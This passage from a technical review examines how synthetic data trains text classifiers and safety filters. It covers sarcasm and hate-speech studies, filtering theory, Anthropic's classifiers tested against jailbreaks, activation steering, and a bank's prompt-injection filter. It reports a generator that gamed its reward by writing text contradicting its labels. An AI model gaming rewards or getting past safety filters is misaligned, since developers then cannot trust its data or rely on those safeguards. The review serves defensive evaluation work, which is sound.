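| Real tweets | 0.72 | 0.60 | 95% |
| None (always "not sarcastic") | 0.77 | 0.43 | – |

Grounding improved both realism and macro-F1. Adding the taxonomy made the texts look more real but lowered macro-F1. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that macro-F1 fell because they used every type of sarcasm equally often, whereas a few types dominate in real life. Filtering produced by far the most realistic texts and the worst classifier, although they say in their abstract that all three strategies helped.

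Some of these classifiers had learned little. The last row implies that about 23% of the test tweets were sarcastic, so the classifier trained on simple prompts must have flagged about 11% of the tweets with a precision of about 0.22, no better than flagging at random. The one trained on similar texts flagged about 25%, with a precision of about 0.30. Flagging a quarter of the tweets at random would have given a macro-F1 of 0.50, so grounding did more than raise the number of flags. ChatGPT still did better, reaching 0.59 by labeling the test tweets itself without any training data.

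The result for the filtered data is close to what a classifier would get by flagging nine in ten tweets at random. This may be because the filter removed most of the non-sarcastic texts and left a very unbalanced training set, but that is only a guess, since Veselovsky and colleagues do not report the class sizes after filtering. They suggest that a better detector might have helped.

### Why filtered texts pass as real

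Veselovsky and colleagues point out that the 56% may not measure faithfulness, because they filtered the texts by the same criterion they used to score them. Keeping only the texts that a detector classifies as real will raise the share that pass that detector, even if the texts are no better in any other way.

Filtering can even move the data further from the real distribution. In this invented example, hateful posts come in three forms and the detector is the best possible one, so it classifies a form as real if it is more common in the real data than in the synthetic data.

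| Form | Real posts | 100 synthetic posts | Kept by the detector | Kept in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sarcasm | 30% | 40 | 0 | 6 |
| Insinuation | 20% | 50 | 0 | 4 |

Filtering raises the share of synthetic posts that pass as real from 10% to 100%, but every remaining post is an insult. The total variation distance between the synthetic and real posts rises from 0.40 to 0.50. A new detector trained on the real and filtered posts would show this increase, because the best possible balanced accuracy rises from 70% to 75%.

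The better filter in the last column keeps each post with a probability proportional to P(x)/Q(x). If the detector was trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic posts and gives a well-calibrated probability D that a post is real, this ratio is D/(1 − D). The 20 posts that remain match the real proportions exactly. But the method discards 80% of the posts and can't supply a form of hate that the LLM never writes.

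Detector filtering can also change the balance between classes. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) analyses such filters theoretically, assuming that the detector's decision does not depend on the label among real examples or among synthetic ones. This assumption fails if the LLM's artefacts are concentrated in one class. For example, if the LLM writes harmless posts naturally but becomes oddly polite when asked for hateful ones, the filter will remove mostly posts labelled hateful.

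### Grounding in other tasks and with newer LLMs

In most studies of other tasks, including real examples in the prompt helped. The review *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025) describes an earlier study of ten tasks in which macro-F1 was about 10% higher when the prompts included a few real examples.

Li and colleagues found a less consistent pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo when they trained classifiers for six tasks on 1,000 synthetic texts each. In five of the tasks, at least one of the two best methods used a prompt with either one real example or a topic from an LLM-written list. A topic list can thus provide some of the variety that grounding does, without using real texts.

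Grounding can make synthetic data worse, as it did for Li and colleagues' yes-or-no questions. A plain prompt without examples gave a macro-F1 of 0.71, while prompts with one to five real examples gave between 0.38 and 0.55. The questions written from real examples contained more words that gave away the answer, such as "only". Li and colleagues suggest that an LLM can leak the label into the text when the prompt specifies it. They still recommend specifying it, because the developer can then control the class balance and the LLM cannot invent labels.

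They also used embeddings to measure how similar the synthetic texts were to the real ones. Texts from all five kinds of prompt had similar scores, and it was unclear whether texts closer to the real data trained better classifiers.

Lago and colleagues more recently tested models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 and found that adding real examples to the prompts had no consistent effect on how easily a classifier learned the synthetic texts. This grounding was weaker than in the sarcasm study because every prompt for a task reused the same few examples, which could show the LLM the desired style but not supply a new topic for each text. The comparison also measured learnability, which did not reliably predict accuracy in their other experiments.

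None of these studies repeats the sarcasm experiment with a newer LLM. They support using many different real texts as seeds, whether public posts or logged inputs from a live system, but they don't show how much a current LLM would gain from it.

### Filtering by label

A different kind of filter, like the one used on the hate speech paraphrases, keeps a text only if a classifier trained on real data assigns it the intended label. This can remove both errors and useful new examples.

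Suppose an LLM writes 100 posts under the label "hateful". Sixty are hateful in familiar ways, 20 are hateful in ways that are missing from the real training data, and 20 are harmless. A filter keeps only the posts that the old classifier flags as hateful, which are 90% of the familiar posts, 20% of the new kinds and 10% of the harmless ones. That leaves 54 familiar posts, 4 new ones and 2 harmless ones. Wrong labels fall from 20% to 3% of the posts, but new kinds of hate also fall, from 20% to 7%. If the developer wanted the synthetic posts to cover those new kinds, the filter has removed most of their value.

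Published results are mixed:

- *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) reduced 200 synthetic texts to 68 and improved performance by 1.9%. Removing texts from the wrong category helped, while keeping only the texts with the lowest training loss made the set smaller without harming performance.
- Koedinger (2025), in *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation*, used GPT-4o to write additional student answers for an automatic assessment system. Filtering out inconsistent answers did not help.
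- *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026) found no measurable benefit from filtering synthetic images for a model that locates people's joints. The score was 0.753 with filtering and 0.761 without, but each figure comes from a single training run.

Lago and colleagues kept the third of each synthetic dataset that a classifier labelled correctly most often during training. These subsets tended to give stronger and more consistent results than other selections, especially on test data with a distribution shift. Unlike the usual label filter, this classifier had learned from the synthetic texts themselves, so it can recognise a new kind of example if the LLM produces enough of them, but it can also learn an error that the LLM makes consistently.

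A developer can check what a label filter removes by having annotators read a random sample of the rejected texts. If many have correct labels, the filter is too similar to the old classifier.

### How accurate a filter has to be

In *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024) calculated how much filtering is needed when some synthetic labels are wrong. They used random matrix theory, which describes large matrices with random entries, to predict the accuracy of a simple linear classifier. In their model, the real data form two clusters, one for each class, and the generator estimates the clusters' mean and spread from a limited number of real examples.

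Let ε be the share of synthetic labels that are wrong. A filter keeps a correctly labeled example with probability φ and a wrongly labeled one with probability ρ. For a classifier trained only on synthetic data, the strength of the signal is proportional to

φ(1 − ε) − ρε.

The first term is the share of all generated examples that survive with a correct label, and the second is the share that survive with a wrong one. When the two are equal, half of the surviving labels are wrong and the classifier does no better than chance. This happens at

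ε* = φ/(φ + ρ).

Without a filter, φ and ρ are both 1 and the critical error rate is 50%. With φ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.3, it rises to 73%.

Filtering helps only if it removes wrongly labeled examples at a higher rate than correctly labeled ones. If half of the labels are wrong, a filter that keeps 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones lowers the error rate to about 18%. A filter that keeps 50% of both leaves the error rate at 50% and discards half of the data.

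Earlier theory, which assumed unlimited synthetic data, predicted a sudden drop in accuracy at the critical error rate. El Firdoussi and colleagues show that accuracy declines gradually when there are limited examples and many features. Label errors can therefore reduce accuracy well before half the labels are wrong.

In the theory, a generator that misjudges the spread of the real data lowers accuracy even when every label is correct. Suppose the real data have a variance of 1 in every direction of a 500-dimensional space. A generator fitted to 500 examples will estimate variances between about 0 and 4, depending on the direction. With 50,000 examples, the range narrows to about 0.81 to 1.21. Synthetic data are therefore most likely to help if the generator has learned from enough real examples and the filter removes wrongly labeled examples much more often than correctly labeled ones.

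Experiments with product reviews, handwritten digits and safety data broadly followed these predictions. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added synthetic data, provided the filter was accurate. When the filter was weak or absent, accuracy fell considerably at first and improved, if at all, only with very large amounts of synthetic data.

One experiment used synthetic data to train a classifier that labels question-and-answer pairs as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained an LLM on 12,000 human-labeled pairs and had it write about 120,000 more. Two other LLMs labeled the new pairs, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, checked the labels. Pairs from Llama 3.1 8B gave a larger gain on real test data than pairs from the smaller Gemma 2 2B, which fits the prediction about generator quality.

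The theory assumes that the filter is equally likely to misjudge every correctly labeled example. A classifier trained on real posts is much more likely to misjudge unfamiliar ones. In the example with 100 posts, the filter keeps 58 of the 80 correctly labeled posts, so φ is 0.73 overall, but it is 0.90 for familiar posts and only 0.20 for new kinds.

### Selecting examples for usefulness

A filter can select for something other than realism. *LiBaGS* (2026) selects synthetic examples near the decision boundary, in regions that the real data support but do not cover well. Its theoretical analysis explains why the most useful selection may differ from the real distribution.

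Let r be the importance of a region for the decision boundary, and suppose that the error there is proportional to r divided by the number of training examples in the region. The total error is lowest if the number of synthetic examples in each region is

max(0, √(r/λ) − number of real examples),

where the constant λ ensures that the numbers add up to the desired total. An invented example has 50 real examples and room for 50 synthetic ones:

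| Region | Importance | Real examples | Synthetic, faithful | Synthetic, best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical posts | 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Posts near the boundary | 4 | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Unusual posts | 1 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The total error is 0.51 with the faithful selection and 0.18 with the best one. However, the formula assumes that a synthetic example is equal to a real one. This assumption is least plausible near the boundary, where labels are often wrong.

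*Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) instead estimates how useful each synthetic example is during training, using gradients from the real training data. A gradient shows how the classifier's parameters would have to change to reduce its error. If g_s is the gradient for a synthetic example and g_r the average gradient for the real data, a small training step of size η on the synthetic example changes the error on the real data by about

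−η g_s · g_r.

A positive product means that the step also reduces the error on real data. The method improved accuracy in image classification and LLM training while using fewer synthetic examples. In a commercial ad-ranking system, training with the full synthetic pool gave worse results than using real data alone, but training with the selected examples gave better results.

Selecting synthetic examples that reduce error on the real training data can favour shortcuts. If slurs predict the label in that data, an example that strengthens the classifier's reliance on slurs reduces the error and so looks useful. The classifier still needs to be tested on data with a different distribution.

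### How much synthetic data to add

Mixing in real data can correct flaws that prompts and filters leave behind. In Li and colleagues' most extreme case, a classifier trained on 1,000 synthetic questions had a macro-F1 of 0.19, and adding 100 real questions raised it to 0.75. The average score rose in all six tasks, by between 0.03 and 0.16. Synthetic data helped less when there was more real data. Adding it to 100 real examples improved scores on all six tasks, but adding it to 1,000 improved scores on only four, each by less than 5%.

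Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, derive a theory of the best mixture. They give the synthetic data a weight w and the real data a weight 1 − w, and use the idea of stability. A training method is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the resulting model's error on any input. Leaving out constants, their limit on the expected error has the form

lowest possible error + w · W + (1 − w) · S.

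W is the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic data. S measures instability, and it shrinks as the synthetic weight or the number of real examples increases. A higher synthetic weight therefore makes training more stable but pulls the model towards the wrong distribution. As the weight rises, error follows a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point at a mix of real and synthetic data. If W is zero, it is best to give synthetic data all the weight.

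This bound, like Odunlami and colleagues' guarantee, relies on a Lipschitz condition. Without one, a small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee anything about accuracy on real data.

Shidani and colleagues also calculate that, for a simpler model called kernel regression, the best amount of synthetic data is proportional to N raised to a power between 0.75 and 0.78, where N is the number of real examples. With 16 times as many real examples, the best amount of synthetic data is only 8 to 9 times as large, so the best ratio of synthetic to real data falls by nearly half.

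The researchers tested the theory on a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. They trained it on 100 real scans and added between 0.25 and 8 times as much synthetic data. Adding more real scans always reduced the error on 20 held-out scans. With synthetic scans, the error followed the predicted U-shape, falling at first and then rising as more were added. Deliberately making the synthetic scans noisier sharpened the U. The generator had learned from the rest of a much larger collection from the same source, so it could add information that the 100 scans lacked. A developer with only 100 scans in total might gain much less.

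Shidani and colleagues recommend one to two synthetic examples for every real one, but their formula cannot reliably identify the best ratio for a given dataset. For the brain scans, it gave 1.96 with the original brightness values, close to the observed optimum of 2, but 0.12 after they rescaled the same images to a variance of 1. They acknowledge this sensitivity to scaling as a limitation.

Other studies found the best results outside the recommended range. Koedinger had the most success with 80% synthetic data, or four synthetic examples for each real one, and the best patent mixtures contained 70 to 80% synthetic text. Odunlami and colleagues advise generating far more synthetic examples than the number of real ones a developer would need. In a simple experiment, they trained classifiers on points from a disc and tested them on points from a ring inside it. With few training points,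 the results varied much more than when they trained on the ring itself, because a small sample from the disc might include few points in the ring.

The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to different situations. Odunlami and colleagues trained on synthetic data alone, with correct labels and full coverage of the real inputs, so extra examples could only help. When real and synthetic data are mixed, extra synthetic examples also reduce the influence of the real ones, unless the developer fixes the total weight of the synthetic data.

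The best weight depends on the unknown errors in the synthetic data, so the developer has to find it by training classifiers with several ratios, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 synthetic examples per real one, and comparing them on real validation data. The final score should come from a separate real test set, because the best of six validation scores is partly luck. The developer should set both sets aside before choosing seeds for grounded prompts or training a filter. Otherwise, a paraphrase of a test post could end up in the training data and inflate the score.

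The validation data should also come from the setting where the classifier will operate. For the hate speech classifiers, validation on posts from the original source would have shown no benefit from adding paraphrases, even though the scores on both shifted tests rose.

Small validation sets can detect only large differences between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of 500 posts, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about 3 percentage points. If only 50 of those posts are hateful and the classifiers disagree on ten of them, the margin of error on the difference in recall is about 12 points.

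## Text safety filters trained on synthetic data

A text safety filter checks the messages users send to an LLM, the LLM's answers, or both, and flags the harmful ones. Many developers of these filters have fewer than fifty real examples of what they want to catch, which would make a small test set. The logs of a live system contain plenty of harmless messages but few harmful ones, and on a subject such as chemical weapons there may be almost none.

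Safety training adds to the shortage. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that as LLMs become safer, they produce fewer violations for a detector to learn from. Many filters also enforce rules specific to one application, such as a ban on financial advice from a bank's chatbot, and public datasets rarely cover those rules. Developers therefore ask an LLM to write the harmful examples. But the LLM has usually learned to refuse such requests and may soften the examples it does write, as happened with the paraphrased hate speech.

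Pushing the generator towards harder examples can also produce mislabelled data. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, rewarded a generator for examples that a small safety classifier got wrong. Each example had an intended label, so the generator could easily earn the reward by writing text that contradicted the label. It soon did this, writing unsafe text for examples labelled safe and safe text for examples labelled unsafe.

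Ordinary fine-tuning on difficult examples worked better. After the classifier trained on 10,000 texts from a generator tuned this way, its F1 rose on three of four test sets. On the fourth, ToxicChat, a set of conversations between real users and a chatbot, F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.57, but AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 0.74 to 0.78. AUPR doesn't depend on a threshold, so the classifier probably ranked the conversations better but its threshold no longer suited them. HarmBench contains only unsafe prompts, so the gain in F1 there (from 0.84 to 0.87) may only mean that the classifier flagged more prompts in general, whether safe or unsafe.

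### From written rules to training data

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters for a subject where real examples are especially scarce, the scientific knowledge behind chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built the training data in four steps:

1. It wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which classes of content to allow. The rules permit recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.
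2. Claude helped to generate prompts and answers for every class, both permitted and forbidden.
3. An augmentation step translated these texts into other languages and varied their style.
4. A contractor supplied a fixed set of harmless queries to reduce false alarms.

Anthropic then trained one classifier to screen users' messages and another to screen Claude's answers. When a new kind of misuse appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

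Both classes contain synthetic text, so Claude's style alone doesn't reveal the label, which limits source-label confounding. But the contractor's queries appear only in the harmless class, so traces of that source could still help predict the label. Experts can check the labels by reading the generated texts and deciding whether the rules forbid them, which doesn't require any real harmful messages. It is much harder to check whether the forbidden texts resemble what a malicious user would write, because nobody has a representative sample of such messages.

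Anthropic tested how well the filters block harmful requests in two ways. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get past a model's safety training, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This test has a weakness, since an LLM may leave the same kinds of message out of both the test and the training data. In the other test, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions from a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked for all ten.

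The prototype also refused too many harmless queries. The full paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the researchers then recalibrated the thresholds and expanded the augmentation. The updated filters raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from its website. In a later public demonstration with eight questions, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts, and one team found a universal jailbreak. The participants' messages were real, but the participants were competing for prizes and may write differently from the people the filters are meant to stop.

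Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage successor to the earlier filters. A small classifier first reads Claude's internal activations for every exchange. If it flags an exchange, a larger classifier reads both the user's message and the answer, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The first stage can tolerate more false alarms because a flag triggers a second check instead of a refusal. In one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. It increased computation by about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the earlier filters.

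### What a low refusal rate tests

The refusal rate measures how often the filter blocks real harmless messages. A rate of 0.05% is good evidence that the harmless training examples were useful for training the filter. It is weaker evidence that they cover what ordinary users write, because if they had left out much of it, the filter might well have mistaken those messages for harmful ones.

Refusal rates are weaker evidence that the synthetic data are faithful, because they also depend on the filter's threshold. A filter that flags nothing has a refusal rate of zero, whatever its training data. The 2025 filters had new thresholds as well as new data, so the drop in refusals after the prototype doesn't show which change helped. Anthropic puts the successor's refusal rate 87% below the original system's, but the architecture also changed, so that figure doesn't isolate any improvement in the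 synthetic texts.

Anthropic describes the 2025 increase of 0.38 points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, as not statistically significant. The filters may still have had an effect. A filter that blocks messages can only add refusals, so the uncertainty is mainly about how large the increase would be in a bigger sample.

A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose one message in 1,000 concerns advanced chemistry. If all the wrongly refused messages come from this group, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the filter refuses half of the group's messages. To detect this, a developer would have to calculate the rate separately for chemistry students, translators, novelists and other groups whose messages may look suspicious.

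None of these figures measures recall for harmful messages. For the successor, Anthropic reports that testers found one high-risk vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours of attempts and 198,000 queries. That is 0.005 vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries, the lowest rate of any system Anthropic has evaluated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the accompanying paper, counts queries only from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, presumably to leave out people who weren't trying to break the filter. The rate is also very uncertain because it is based on one discovery. If discoveries were independent, the true rate could be more than five times as high. The rate also depends on how skilled and persistent the testers were, and it doesn't measure the share of real harmful messages that the filter misses.

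### Base rates in production traffic

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how rare harm is. Suppose one query in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter has a recall of 95% and flags 0.05% of harmless queries. These are the expected results for 10 million queries:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 9,994,900 |

The filter's precision is 95/5,095, or about 2%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless queries, its precision would be above 99.9%.

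Even with 100% recall, precision would still be about 2%. If the filter instead flagged only 0.005% of harmless queries, precision would rise to 16%. This is one reason developers put so much effort into harmless training examples, including ones that closely resemble harmful text.

Production traffic also reveals very little about recall. If the filter in the example missed every harmful query, it would flag 5,000 queries instead of 5,095, and the flag rate would fall from 0.051% to 0.050%. Ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide that drop.

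The developer also can't find the missed queries by reading random samples, because an annotator would have to read about two million unflagged queries to expect to find one harmful one. Reading the flagged queries is much easier and would turn up 95 real harmful ones, but comparing the synthetic examples with those would only compare them with messages the filter already recognises. Adding the 95 to the training set could reinforce the filter's bias towards such messages, much as filtering by an old classifier's labels did.

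The most productive place to search is just below the filter's threshold. If the filter ranks queries well, most of the five harmful queries it missed may be among the highest-scoring unflagged ones, and annotators could read several thousand of those. But a harmful query unlike anything in the training data may get a very low score, and this search would miss it.

### Steering a model towards violations

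If asking an LLM for harmful text doesn't work, a developer can change its internal activations while it writes. Deshpande and colleagues tested this method, called activation steering, as a source of training data for detectors. They also asked which properties of the generated texts predicted whether a detector trained on them would be good.

At each layer of the LLM, steering adds a vector v to the activations h:

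h ← h + λv.

The vector v points towards a concept such as toxicity, and λ sets the strength. In the simplest of the four methods tested, v is the average activation for 128 examples that show the concept minus the average for 128 that don't. The other methods rescale this vector or get a direction from a trained classifier.

The study covered four concepts: hallucination (false statements), sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts), toxicity, and answers not supported by a given document. For each concept, the researchers replaced the positive examples in a public dataset with steered texts from OLMo-2-7B, an open LLM, and kept the original negative examples. They then trained another LLM, Mistral 7B, as a detector and tested it on original examples of both kinds. Four concepts, four steering methods and seven strengths gave 112 runs. For comparison, they trained two more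 detectors per concept, one on the original positives and one on texts from a carefully revised prompt that asked for violations.

The table gives AUROC on the test examples.

| Concept | Original positives | Prompted texts | Best of 28 steered sets | Steered sets that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 |
| Unsupported answers | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 |
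| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 |

Steering beat prompting in 29 of the 112 runs, and none of the steered sets matched the original examples. Another 24 runs, all for unsupported answers, steered one layer at a time. The researchers count 12 of these as beating prompting, which gives the abstract's total of 41 out of 136. They report that steering one layer did slightly better than steering every layer with the same method, which they say beat prompting in 12 of 28 runs. But the paper's detailed results include only seven runs that steered every layer with that method, and all seven beat prompting.

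The abstract says steering beat prompting on three of four concepts, but this compares the best of 28 steering runs with a single prompting run, which favours steering. For hallucination, the steered set with the best validation score reached 0.988 on the test, slightly below prompting. The published scores for hallucination and sycophancy are also consistent with test sets of just 50 positive and 50 negative examples. In a set that small, an AUROC near 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.05, so even the gain for sycophancy is uncertain. The result for unsupported answers is more convincing, because 19 of the 28 steering runs beat prompting.

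Steering also needs real violations. The researchers used 128 positive examples to calculate each vector and another 100 to tune the settings. They don't report how well a detector trained directly on those 228 examples would do, the comparison a developer with so little data would most want.

### Clear violations that made poor training data

In the study, detectors tended to perform worse when their training texts showed the target concept more strongly. An LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored how strongly a sample of texts from each setting showed the concept. Across the 28 runs for each concept, this score correlated negatively with the detector's AUROC, with correlations ranging from −0.41 for sycophancy to −0.79 for toxicity.

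Strong steering damages other properties of the text. With the simplest method, raising the steering strength λ made hallucinations more pronounced, but it also made answers shorter, less coherent and less varied in vocabulary. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.988 at λ = 0.4 to 0.645 at λ = 1.0. A detector can learn to recognise short, garbled answers without learning to recognise false statements, so it may miss ordinary hallucinations, which are often fluent.

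The experiment's design makes this shortcut especially easy to learn. All the positive training examples were steered and all the negative ones were original, so source and label were completely confounded. The prompted sets had the same problem, though their artefacts may have differed. Deshpande and colleagues warn that detectors may overfit to changes in length and loss of diversity. The correlations alone can't show whether clear violations are harmful in themselves, because the runs with clearer violations often had less coherent text too.

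The researchers measured diversity within each text by the variety of its words. To measure diversity across a set, they compressed all the texts together, as in a zip file. Repetitive texts compress more, so a set that shrinks a lot has little diversity. They also counted how many four-word sequences were distinct.

As steering strength (λ) rose, diversity across the set fell in seven of eight combinations of concept and model, even when individual texts remained varied. This can happen if, for example, every sycophantic answer begins with the same compliment but continues with different words.

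The researchers recommend choosing the steering settings by the harmonic mean of three scores, for coherence, diversity and success in showing the concept, because this mean is low if any one score is low. For example, hypothetical scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.24, while three scores of 0.6, which have the same ordinary average, have a harmonic mean of 0.6.

The table shows how well different scores predicted AUROC. The diversity score here is the one based on four-word sequences.

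| Concept | Success | Coherence | Success and coherence | Success, coherence and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.77 | +0.81 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Sycophancy | −0.41 | −0.69 | +0.38 | +0.43 |
| Unsupported answers | −0.57 | +0.60 | −0.05 | +0.27 |
| Toxicity | −0.79 | +0.88 | +0.08 | +0.43 |

Adding diversity made the combined score more reliable, but it remained a modest predictor of AUROC, since even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only 18% of the variation. Coherence alone predicted AUROC much better for three of the concepts, but its correlation had the wrong sign for sycophancy. A developer who doesn't know in advance which case applies may still prefer the combined score. In the 24 runs that steered one layer, the combined scores correlated more strongly with AUROC, at 0.62 to 0.65.

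In these results, synthetic texts replaced the original positives. Deshpande and colleagues explain that when they kept the original positives and added steered texts, even poor ones led to about the same AUROC as the original data alone, so augmentation was useless for comparing steering settings. Augmentation can therefore conceal bad synthetic data, since a strong detector with enough real examples may tolerate it. A filter for a new kind of harm doesn't have those real examples.

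### A filter tested only on real queries

The most direct way to measure utility is to keep all synthetic text out of the test set. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tested filters this way for two internal applications at JPMorgan Chase. A search tool for financial reports needed a filter for prompt injection (attempts to make an LLM depart from its instructions), and a help chatbot for a cash management product needed a filter for off-topic questions.

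The training data began with harmless queries from the applications' logs. A generator LLM received some of these queries, along with a written definition of what the filter should block, and wrote unsafe queries in a similar style. Another LLM, the discriminator, saw one real and one synthetic query and explained which was which. An optimiser then used these explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt. This repeated for a set number of rounds or until further changes brought little improvement.

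The injection filter was trained on 500 real safe queries and 500 synthetic unsafe ones, and the off-topic filter on 250 of each, so a query's label always showed whether it was real or synthetic. This caused a problem when the researchers let the optimiser rewrite the discriminator's prompt as well. The optimiser soon changed the prompt so that the discriminator looked for harmful content instead of signs of synthetic writing, because harm identified the source just as reliably. The researchers then kept the prompt fixed.

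The filter can learn to recognise synthetic writing instead of harm. Removing the generator's most obvious artefacts makes synthetic writing harder to recognise, but the discriminator compares synthetic unsafe queries only with real safe ones. It can push the unsafe queries towards the style of the application's ordinary users, though it has no examples of how real unsafe queries differ from safe ones in length, wording or subject.

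Human annotators labeled real queries for the test. The table compares the full method with data from a single pass through the generator. Both use the same small model, Gemma 3 1B, as the filter. The last row is calculated from the class sizes.

| Training data | Injection: macro-F1 | Injection: accuracy | Off-topic: macro-F1 | Off-topic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.92 | 95% | 0.66 | 76% |
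| Single pass | 0.86 | 92% | 0.45 | 73% |
| None (never flags) | 0.45 | 80% | 0.44 | 77% |

The injection result is strong evidence that synthetic unsafe queries can train a useful filter. If the filter had relied only on the generator's style, it would have missed most of the real unsafe queries. GPT-5.2, a much larger LLM working only from a prompt, had a macro-F1 of 0.73. For off-topic queries, the filter's accuracy was slightly below that of never flagging anything. The published scores imply that it caught about half of the off-topic queries and that about half of its flags were wrong.

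The injection test contained 467 safe and 114 unsafe queries. The paper gives only macro-F1 and accuracy, and the rounded figures fit any recall from about 75% to 100%. Sampling adds more uncertainty. If the filter caught 90% of the 114 unsafe queries, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points. If it caught 50% of the 46 off-topic queries, the margin would be about 14 points. These margins assume that the test queries are a random sample of the unsafe queries each application receives, and they don't include differences between training runs.

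### Test prompts from other sources

Many developers have no real unsafe queries to test their filters on, so they use synthetic tests or public collections. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on that choice. It describes filters for LLM agents, which can take actions such as running code. 74 open LLMs wrote the training data as pairs of texts, one harmful and one harmless, with similar surface features. Both texts in a pair are synthetic, so a filter is less likely to learn to use signs of synthetic origin to predict the label.

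On the developers' own benchmarks, which came from a similar pipeline with different prompts, all four filters had an F1 of at least 94%. The largest filter scored 91.3% on prompts adapted from five public datasets. The real drop in performance is probably larger than the drop in F1, because the public set contained a higher share of harmful prompts, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. A filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 80% on the public set and 63% on the developers' own set of queries.

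Even the public set is not a sample of real traffic. The developers started with 562 prompts and expanded them to 3,435 by machine translation. Seven LLMs voted on the labels, and two of them had also checked the training data. If those two make the same mistakes about what counts as harmful, the filter can learn those mistakes and the test may count them as correct.

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) taught a filter new formats with synthetic data, made by rewriting 1,000 public safety cases as conversations and as records of agents at work. On three benchmarks in unfamiliar formats, F1 rose by an average of 45 points, while scores for ordinary prompts and answers barely changed. The rewritten cases were useful, but the gain didn't require them to resemble the records of agents that cause harm in practice, and it doesn't show whether they do.

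Published benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to performance on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared filters from several companies on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Every filter was less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. The margin of error for the new set is about 8 points, so the smallest gap could be due to chance.

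Part of the gap comes from a change in class balance. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. Suppose a filter recognises 45% of harmful prompts and 95% of harmless ones in both sets. Its accuracy would fall from 64% to 48% from the change in balance alone. For the filter with the largest gap, which recognised most harmful prompts overall, the change in balance could explain only a few points.

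The comparison does not show whether synthetic training data caused the drop in accuracy. The filters differ in training data, design and the policies they enforce, and some may have been trained on the public prompts. Young also notes that the new prompts may come from a different distribution. To test the effect of synthetic data, a developer would have to train one version of a filter on real examples and another on synthetic examples, then compare how much each version's accuracy dropped.

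### Checks for each class

The checks available to a developer differ between the two classes:

| Question | Harmless class | Harmful class |
|---|---|---|
| Are the synthetic labels correct? | Yes, by having annotators read the texts | Yes, in the same way |
| Do the synthetic texts resemble real ones? | Yes, by comparing them with logged messages | Only by comparing them with the few real examples found |
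| Do they cover the real messages? | Yes, for current traffic | Only for known kinds of harm |
| How often is the filter wrong in use? | Yes, from a random sample | No, because the missed messages are unknown |
| How will it handle kinds of message nobody has yet sent? | No | No |

For the harmless class, a developer can use word counts, a real-versus-synthetic detector and coverage, since these need only real examples for comparison. The false alarm rate is also easy to estimate. If the filter flags 50 of 100,000 random messages, annotators can read all 50 to see which are harmless. If all 50 are harmless, the estimated rate is 0.05%, with a margin of error of about 0.014 percentage points.

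Annotators can measure how many of the texts generated for the harmful class are in fact harmful, and the developer can test whether the filter reacts to stock phrases added to harmless messages. Holding out one generator's texts from training can reveal whether the filter relies on generator style. The developer can roughly estimate recall using real examples from past incidents or paid testers. If the filter catches all 20 real examples, a 95% lower limit on its recall is 86%, provided that future harmful messages resemble those 20. Deshpande and colleagues advise testing a detector on an independent collection of real harmful content before using it, and not only on held-out synthetic examples.

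A developer cannot check harmful or harmless messages of a kind that nobody has written or thought to generate. A new product feature may bring in unfamiliar harmless messages and cause many false alarms, but users will complain and a new sample of traffic will show the problem. When the filter misses a new kind of harmful message, there is no flag, so the developer may learn of it only after someone has acted on the answer.

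## Activation probes trained on staged behaviour

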